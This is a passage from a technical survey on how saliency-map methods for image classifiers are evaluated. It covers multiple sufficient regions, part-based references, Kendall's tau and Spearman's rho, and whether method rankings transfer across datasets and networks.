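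The network that accepts either part needs only the head or only the body, so a map of either one correctly shows which pixels are enough. Measured against the outline of the whole animal, the head map has an IoU of 0.2 and the body map has an IoU of 0.8, only because the body is larger. A map that marks both parts scores 1.0, and is the correct answer if the question is which pixels the network can use.

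Giving every pixel a single importance score doesn't solve the problem. Let $h$ and $b$ be 1 if the head and the body are visible and 0 if they are hidden. We can describe the network that needs both parts as $f=hb$, and the one that accepts either as $f=h+b-hb$. The first is Sarpong and Commey's product of two inputs, for which Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero splits the credit equally. With the same baseline, the head's score in the network that accepts either part is

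$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$$

and by symmetry the body gets one half too. The maps for the two networks are identical, even though hiding the head changes the prediction of one network and not the other. Plain gradients at the complete image do distinguish them, but they give both parts a score of zero in the network that accepts either, as if it used neither.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied such cases with artificial data whose labels follow logical rules like "and" and "or". They distinguish the smallest sets of inputs that determine the class from the full set of inputs that contain relevant information, and warn that researchers often confuse the two when testing saliency methods. For example, a map that marks only the head does poorly on deletion because the body remains and the classifier's score doesn't fall. None of the saliency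 methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every case. They recommend scoring pairs of inputs as well as single inputs, which can show whether the head and body replace each other or work together.

A photograph can contain more than one region that is sufficient for a classifier's prediction. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet test photograph into 49 patches and searched for small combinations of patches that kept at least 90% of VGG's original confidence. Ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image, were enough in 80% of the photographs. Their most thorough search found only one such region in 79% of the photographs and two to four non-overlapping regions in 18%. If two regions could share one patch, 31% of the photographs had two to five.

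These percentages are lower than the paper's claim of about two separate regions per photograph would suggest, and they don't fit its reported average of 1.87 for the same search. Even the lower figure amounts to thousands of pictures in a test set of 50,000. The search could also have missed regions, because it didn't try every combination of patches. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, a 2023 paper, presents another program that searches for sufficient regions in different parts of the same photograph.

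Some of the ambiguity comes from photographs that show several objects of the same class. SEAMS often marks only one or a few of the strawberries in a basket, because they are enough to preserve the prediction. This map would have a low IoU with an annotation that outlines every strawberry. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reasonably treats the omission as a consequence of looking only for sufficient pixels. However, a user who wants to know whether the network recognises the other strawberries needs a different map.

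*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that showing people several sufficient regions helped them predict a network's behaviour when part of a picture was hidden. Their average accuracy rose from 57% to 86% with a diagram that showed several regions and how hiding one or two patches from each affected the network. Single heatmaps from Grad-CAM and another method did not significantly improve accuracy. The study used pictures known to have several sufficient regions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

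### Whether the network uses more than it needs

Defenders of object outlines can reasonably reply to all these experiments that a network may recognize an animal from its head alone when we hide everything else, but still combine evidence from the whole animal in an ordinary photograph. If so, an outline of the animal would be a better reference than the smallest sufficient region.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example that partly supports this reply. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph as "washbasin" with a probability of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels kept "washbasin" in first place, but with a probability of only 0.04, which can still be the highest when there are 1,000 classes. Reproducing the original 0.6 required 82% of the image. However, a smaller set had already reached 0.757, so some of the additional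 pixels lowered the probability, and not all of the 82% is evidence for a washbasin.

They also found that adding 10 to 20 pixels to a region sufficient for the prediction "ladybug" changed the prediction to a young newt, although the network classified the complete photograph as a ladybug. A network can therefore classify a fragment differently from a slightly larger one, and neither result shows how it classifies the complete image.

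Two studies that seem to conflict may also be reconciled by distinguishing between keeping a class in first place and keeping its full probability. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, found that vision transformers and ConvNeXt tend to consider several parts of an image jointly, while older convolutional networks could more often reach a confident prediction from any of several smaller sets of parts. But in Kelly and colleagues' study, ConvNeXt and EVA needed the fewest pixels to keep the class first. Both results could hold if a network that combines many parts needs only a fragment of the object to put the class first, but most of the object to reach high confidence. Kelly and colleagues criticise the method behind Jiang and colleagues' analysis because a region can pass its confidence threshold without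 being enough to put the class first. Their own requirement has the opposite weakness, because a region can put the class first with a probability as low as 0.04.

An experiment with four versions of each photograph can separate the possibilities. The tester shows the network the complete gazelle, only its head, only its body, and neither, and records how far the logit of "gazelle" is above the logit of its closest rival. The background stays the same. Four simple networks would give results like these:

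| The network | Both parts | Head only | Body only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only the head | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| accepts either part | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| adds the evidence from both | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| needs both | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head alone is sufficient for the first three networks. The defenders have in mind the network that adds the evidence, and hiding the body lowers that network's logit lead from 8 to 4. Its predicted class stays the same, and its probability against a single rival falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98. The network that accepts either part gives 0.98 in all three pictures with a visible part, so a tester can hardly distinguish the two networks without comparing logits.

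The equation that Brendel and Bethge used for patches also applies to these parts. For the network that adds the evidence from the two parts, hiding both lowers the lead by 8, which is the sum of the drops from hiding each part alone. For the network that accepts either part, hiding both lowers the lead by 4, but hiding only one doesn't lower it. For the network that needs both parts, hiding both also lowers the lead by 4, but the drops from hiding each part alone add up to 8.

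Real photographs make the experiment harder, because a gazelle without a head is an unfamiliar image to the network. Fine-tuning on images with missing patches, as Hesse and colleagues did, would reduce this problem but could also teach the network to rely more on backup features. Testers should therefore repeat the experiment with several ways of filling in the removed parts and check that the four results keep the same pattern.

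### Outlines of parts

One remedy is to annotate the head, body and legs separately. With the head as the reference, the faithful map in the opening example has an IoU of 1.0, and the map of the whole gazelle has 0.2. Relevance mass accuracy now separates the two maps as well, with the same scores. The pointing game separates them less reliably, because if a map is equally bright across the animal and the tester picks one of its brightest pixels at random, that pixel has a one in five chance of landing on the head.

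But the annotator can't know that the head is the right reference. Part outlines only provide the pieces to hide in the four-picture experiment, and the network's responses must determine which pieces matter. Hesse and colleagues used this approach with FunnyBirds, though they removed only one part at a time. Doing the same with photographs requires many more outlines than RIVAL10 has, because its attribute masks cover only ten broad classes.

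If several regions are sufficient, the tester can compare the map with each of them and keep the best result. Let $B$ be the region the map marks, and $R_1,\dots,R_m$ the smallest sufficient combinations of parts:

$$\mathrm{score}(B)=\max_{k}\frac{|B\cap R_k|}{|B\cup R_k|}$$

For the network that accepts either part, the head map and the body map both score 1.0. The map of the whole gazelle scores 0.8 because it also includes the 1,000 pixels of the head. A tester who wants maps to show everything the network can use should compare them with the head and body together, which returns the scores to 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Some methods are designed to show everything the network can use. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to draw masks that preserve the prediction and leave as little evidence as possible outside. For a classifier that accepts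 either part, such a mask has to cover both. Stalder and colleagues scored their masks against object outlines, which suits this aim only if the classifier can use the entire object.

Part outlines also assume that people and networks divide an object in the same way. The BagNets' evidence for a groom lay where the suit meets the neck, so hiding either part would destroy it. Their evidence for a tench included the angler's fingers, which outlines of the fish's parts would miss. A grid of patches does not require named parts, but it can cut through the features that the network uses. Running the experiment with both part outlines and a grid would show whether the conclusion depends on how the tester divided the image.

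## Whether rankings carry over between simple and complex datasets

An engineer who can't tell which parts of a gazelle a network uses to recognize it might test saliency methods on simpler images, where the answer is clearer, and then use the best method on photographs. This assumes that the methods that do best on simple images also do best on photographs. Researchers can check this by ranking the same methods on several datasets and comparing the rankings.

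### How to compare two rankings

Suppose five methods finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one dataset and B, A, C, E, D on another. Five methods form ten pairs. The two rankings agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two, A with B and D with E. Kendall's tau is the difference between these counts as a share of all pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{8-2}{10}=0.6$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Another common measure, Spearman's rho, uses the number of places $d_i$ that each of the $n$ methods moves:

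$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\cdot 4}{5\cdot 24}=0.8$$

The same two rankings get 0.6 on one measure and 0.8 on the other, so we can't directly compare figures from studies that use different measures.

Neither number measures whether the winner stays the same. In the example, tau is fairly high but the winner changes from A to B. If A stayed first and the other four methods finished in reverse order, tau would be −0.2, yet someone who only wanted the best method would still choose correctly. A high tau can also arise by chance when there are few methods. Two random orderings of five methods have a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time.

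### Eight datasets, from digits to photographs

Gevaert and colleagues compared saliency methods on eight datasets. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), which have grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. They used a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), which have 32 by 32 colour images, and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects) and Places-365 (scenes), which have 224 by 224 photographs. They tested 14 methods in 2022, and their 2024 revision lists 17, adding Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and the region-based method XRAI.

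For each dataset, they took 256 images that the network had classified correctly and computed a range of scores, including several versions of deletion and insertion. They then tested whether each method beat a map of random numbers, and measured the size of its advantage as

$$d=\frac{\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

where $\mu_d$ is the average difference between the two scores on the same image and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of that difference. They rescaled the results so that the best method on each score had a value of 1. The rescaled values therefore show how methods compare on one dataset, but not whether a method did better on MNIST than on ImageNet.

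The results varied strongly between datasets. On MNIST, most methods beat the random map on nearly all scores. On FashionMNIST, Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, and Grad-CAM and its relatives did much worse than the other methods.

On CIFAR-10, the leading methods fell into two groups. XRAI, KernelSHAP, LIME, and Grad-CAM and its relatives produce coarse maps, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients that uses training images as baselines) produce fine-grained maps. Each group beat the other on some scores. The same split appeared on CIFAR-100 and on all three collections of large photographs. On SVHN, by contrast, Gevaert and colleagues found in 2022 that the three fine-grained methods beat the random map on every score.

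The ranking of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP reversed between ImageNet and MNIST. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines, so it takes much longer to compute. On ImageNet, it beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images for most scores. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT won on most images for almost every score. One possible reason is that a single blank baseline represents "no digit" better than it represents "no gazelle", but the experiment didn't test this.

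XRAI also behaved differently on simple and complex images. Gevaert and colleagues replaced each network's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. A method failed if the rank correlation between the old and new maps was above 0.2 in absolute value. XRAI passed on MNIST, where its inventors had tested it, but failed on other datasets. It divides the image into regions before scoring them, and in a photograph the region boundaries may make the two maps similar whatever the network's weights. Plain gradients, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients passed on all eight datasets. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and later work suggests the test may favour noisy maps, because random noise also has a correlation near zero.

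### Ten classes and a hundred

MNIST and ImageNet differ in image size, colour, subject, network and number of classes, so the reversal between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP could have many causes. Other pairs of datasets have more in common:

| Datasets | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and FashionMNIST | image size, network design, 10 classes | digits or clothing | several methods do much worse on clothing |
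| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | image size, network design, 10 classes | objects or house numbers | the split between coarse and fine-grained methods appears only on CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | image size, network design | 10 or 100 classes | same split |
| ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365 | image size, network design | objects or scenes, 256 to 1,000 classes | same split, few differences |

The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the best test of whether the number of classes affects rankings. If rankings changed mainly because of uncertainty about which features define a class, having ten times as many classes should have had a visible effect. The broad pattern of rankings was the same on both datasets, but it differed between datasets that each had ten classes and showed different subjects.

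This is only moderate evidence that the number of classes doesn't matter much. The similarity is between groups of methods, so individual methods may still have changed rank. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and its 100 classes are far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000. A better experiment would use the same photographs and change only the labels. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 belong to 20 broader categories, so researchers could train one network on the classes and another on the categories, then compare the rankings.

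The number of classes can also affect a score directly, and for one of the scores, having many classes is an advantage. This score counts how many pixels one must remove, in order of saliency, before the network changes its prediction. With two classes, a blank input has about a 50% chance of getting the original prediction, so the prediction may never change, whichever method chose the order. The score then can't separate the methods. Gevaert and colleagues suggest this is why the score rarely distinguished methods from random numbers on two tabular datasets with two classes each, but did better on tabular datasets with three and six classes.

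### Six networks and four collections of photographs

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found that rankings also change among complex datasets. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight saliency methods using six convolutional networks and four datasets: aerial and satellite images in 45 classes, photographs of 101 kinds of food, ImageNet and Places-365. They ranked the methods twice for each of 13 combinations of dataset and network, once removing the most salient pixels first and once the least salient, for a total of 26 rankings.

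They compared the rankings for three of the datasets and three of the networks, and called a Spearman correlation strong if it was above 0.8:

| What changes | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The order of removal | 9 | 0 |

The threshold is strict, since the correlation falls to 0.76 if one of eight methods drops from first to fifth and the others keep their order. But some of the changes in ranking were large. With VGG-19, Guided Backpropagation was among the better methods on ImageNet but third from last on the food photographs. On ImageNet, LRP came last with the network Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19 (all three results are for removing the most salient pixels first).

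The comparisons show that changing only the network often changes the ranking. But the difference between two and five strong correlations is too small to show that networks matter more than datasets, especially because the comparisons reuse the same nine rankings for each order of removal.

Duan and colleagues also compared rankings at different stages of a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on the aerial images, the rankings after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data were almost identical, and the ranking after 50 passes differed only slightly more. The rankings are therefore unlikely to be mostly random. However, a network usually changes less between late stages of one run than between two separate runs, so this result doesn't show whether the ranking would stay similar after retraining from a new random start.

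The team then tried ROAD, whose fill is harder for a network to detect, on four cases. None of the six correlations between these cases was strong. Four of them compared different networks on different datasets, and ROAD was not designed to make those agree. The other two compared cases that differed only in the order of removal. These two are stronger evidence against ROAD, because Rong and colleagues had offered it as a way to make the two orders agree, but two comparisons are too few to be conclusive.

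To produce one overall ranking, Duan and colleagues gave each method a score $\kappa$ chosen to fit

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is the share of cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$. Input × gradient came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Plain gradients scored −0.05 and DeConvNet came last with −3.97. A gap of 0.25 corresponds to a $P$ of only 56%, so the top two are close.

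Duan and colleagues believe that a diverse set of cases helps neutralise the bias from removing pixels. That works if the bias favours different methods in different cases. But all 26 cases remove pixels, so any bias common to all of them would remain in the overall ranking.

### Why SmoothGrad came first so often

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) reported a more encouraging result in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*. They compared 14 saliency methods and two maps that ignore the network, an edge detector and random numbers, on ImageNet, photographs of pets and chest X-rays. They used five convolutional networks for each dataset, and SmoothGrad ranked first in almost all of the 15 combinations of dataset and network.

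This ranking comes from a new test that changes every colour value in the image by one step out of 255, in the direction that should lower the network's confidence according to the gradient. The test then restores the original pixels in order of saliency. The score is the average class probability during the restoration, so higher is better. Because the changes are nearly invisible, the test avoids the strange images that deletion produces. The probability rose or stayed level in 97% of the restoration steps, whereas in the older tests it moved in the expected direction in only about two thirds of the steps.

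The averages over all 15 combinations show how much the choice of score matters:

| Map | New score | Insertion into a blurred image | Insertion into a black image | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.295 |
| Plain gradients | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.371 | 0.293 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.708 | 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.295 |
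| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.401 | 0.332 |
| Random numbers | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 | 0.302 |

Recipro-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, beat SmoothGrad on all three older tests. Plain gradients came second on the new score but did worse than the edge detector on insertion into a black image. Random numbers scored better on average than Grad-CAM on deletion, which supports the team's distrust of that test.

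The success of the two gradient methods follows largely from the way the new score works. If $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to each colour value, the probability of the class after the change is approximately

$$f(x^*)\approx f(x)-\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Restoring value $i$ then recovers about $\epsilon\,|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. The best order is therefore from the largest gradient to the smallest, which is the order the plain gradient map gives. SmoothGrad averages gradients over similar images, so it is likely to do well too. This holds for any network and dataset where the approximation is good, so SmoothGrad's first place in almost every combination is weak evidence that it is the most faithful method in general. The score measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes, and a method can predict that well but still predict poorly what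 happens when the gazelle's head is removed.

Nieradzik and colleagues also report the average Kendall's tau between the 15 rankings. It was 0.466 for the new score, 0.432 for insertion into a blurred image, 0.353 for insertion into a black one, and 0.236 for deletion. The two maps that ignore the network raise the first figure. The new score always placed random numbers last and the edge detector second from last, as a good score should. Sixteen maps form 120 pairs, and 29 of these pairs contain at least one of the two maps, so those 29 always agree. If $\tau'$ is the average tau for the 14 saliency methods alone, then

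$$\frac{29+91\,\tau'}{120}=0.466$$

which gives a $\tau'$ of about 0.30. On average, two rankings therefore agree on the order of about 65% of the pairs of real methods, when chance would give 50%.

This makes the results much closer to those of Duan and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. One paper emphasises that a single method keeps winning, and the other that correlations between complete rankings rarely exceed 0.8. Both can be true, just as A could stay first while the other four methods changed places.

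The studies also tested different methods, with only plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in common. Duan and colleagues left out SmoothGrad. Integrated Gradients ranked above plain gradients overall in Meta-Rank and did better on both insertion tests in the table above, while the two were practically tied on deletion. The new score is the only one of the four that puts plain gradients clearly ahead, so the choice of score explains this disagreement better than the choice of datasets does.

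### From invented birds to ImageNet

None of these three studies includes a synthetic dataset with a known answer. Hesse and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison by testing saliency methods on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet.

The top methods on the bird dataset also led on ImageNet. BagNet's built-in map came first on both. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients came first on the birds and, with an ordinary ResNet-50, on ImageNet. But its correlation on ImageNet was low, so a designer who had chosen it because of the bird results would have made a good choice among the 23 methods tested and still had a map that predicted the network's responses poorly.

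This is also weak evidence about rankings in general. The same team designed both tests, the lists of methods were not identical, and BagNet's map is accurate by construction on any dataset. In SMERF, natural backgrounds lowered every method's scores, but that could happen without changing their ranking, for example if every score fell by 0.2.

### Which causes fit the evidence

The rankings varied even though the scores in these studies mostly measure how the network's output responds to changed pixels and don't depend on human outlines. The uncertain features of ImageNet classes therefore don't explain the disagreements well. They would if testers had scored the maps against outlines, which may be wrong by different amounts on different datasets. Uncertain features could still have an indirect effect, for example if networks with many classes use more redundant features, which deletion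 can miss. But the similar results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give no sign of a large effect of this kind.

Image size probably matters, partly because some scores are noisier on large images. Gevaert and colleagues used one such score, Sensitivity-n, which removes 100 random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the logit with each set's total saliency. A large photograph has 50,176 pixels, so 100 random sets cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and removing scattered pixels destroys little information while their neighbours remain. When the team removed random sets of patches instead, the results were much more stable, especially on the large photographs. For most scores, rankings also varied less from image to image on MNIST and FashionMNIST than on the other datasets. But this variation showed no clear trend between the small colour images and the large photographs,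 so size can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence is most direct for the effect of the network, because Duan and colleagues changed the network while keeping the photographs the same. Fresz and colleagues saw the same effect on their ImageNet mosaics. The similarity between different methods' maps also depends on the network. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Nieradzik and colleagues found an average correlation between methods of 0.48 with ResNet-50, but only 0.22 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. In most comparisons of simple and complex datasets, the network changes along with the images, so researchers can easily mistake an effect of the network for an effect of the dataset. All the networks in these three studies are convolutional and date from 2022 or earlier, so the rankings may not apply to newer vision transformers.

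A network's weaknesses can also look like a fault in the saliency method. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues this about robustness, the tendency of a map to stay the same when the image changes slightly. Benchmarks often report robustness alongside faithfulness, which is a different property. In one of the paper's examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value made a network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. A faithful map should change when the network's response changes that much.

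Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare the maps of an image $x$ and an altered image $\tilde x$ only if

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_2\le\rho$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are limits that the tester chooses. They trained one accurate and one inaccurate network on each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. That design can help to separate the effect of a poor network from the effect of a poor method, which a comparison between one MNIST network and one ImageNet network can't do. Two networks can still give the same logit for different reasons, and so can one network on two images, so the condition reduces the problem without removing it.

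The choice of score itself strongly affects the rankings. Duan and colleagues found no strong correlation between the results of the two orders of removal even with the same network and photographs, so the dataset can't explain the difference. The two orders do measure different things, since one tests the brightest part of the map and the other the darkest. Gevaert and colleagues found another possible bias in a test that pastes a patch onto the photograph to change the prediction, then compares the most salient pixels with the patch. Coarse methods did best, and the team suggests that the network may need only a few pixels of the patch. A fine-grained map that correctly marks only those pixels would then get a lower score.

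Gevaert and colleagues also found that changing the fill in a test on ImageNet usually preserved which images scored high and which scored low, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.92. Tomsett and colleagues had found that changing the fill could change which method scored best. Both findings can be true because Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlations across images for each method and then averaged them. If a new fill raises one method's score by the same amount on every image, that method's correlation is perfect, but it can still move above other methods in the ranking.

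Finally, a change in ranking between networks could be correct, because some methods suit some networks better than others. For a linear model, plain gradients show exactly how strongly the output depends on each input, but in other models they miss inputs whose effect has levelled off. Grad-CAM gives each feature a single weight. This loses nothing in a ResNet, which averages each feature over the last grid, but it is only an approximation in a VGG network, where later layers treat the grid's cells differently.

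### What agreement and disagreement prove

If DeepLIFT wins on a simple dataset and DeepSHAP wins on ImageNet, both benchmarks may be right, because each method may be more faithful to the network on which it won. One or both benchmarks may also be wrong. The disagreement refutes the claim that one ranking holds for both settings, but it doesn't show that natural photographs are unsuitable for testing or that the simple images are too artificial.

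Disagreement between two scores is more informative when both are meant to measure the same thing on the same network and images. If both are meant to measure how well a method predicts the effect of replacing the same patches with the same fill, and they rank DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP in opposite orders, at least one ranking is wrong. Most published scores use different definitions of "removal" and "importance", so even scores that seem to conflict in this way often measure different things.

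Gevaert and colleagues recommend that engineers run the tests on their own data and network, starting with a pilot study to choose the scores. Engineers then don't have to assume that a ranking carries over from MNIST. The paper suggests choosing scores that rank the methods consistently from one image to the next and don't duplicate each other. But a score can meet both conditions without measuring faithfulness, so the engineer still needs a case with a known answer to check that it does.

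Agreement between datasets has the same weakness. A benchmark that ranked saliency methods by their speed might produce nearly the same order on MNIST, FunnyBirds and ImageNet, with a tau close to 1, without measuring faithfulness. Less obvious biases can have the same effect. Song and colleagues found that ROAR favours blurred maps, so a method that always produces blurrier maps than another may rank above it on every dataset for that reason alone. The new score of Nieradzik and colleagues favours gradients on every network for which the approximation holds. In both cases, adding more datasets would make the ranking seem more reliable without making it more valid.
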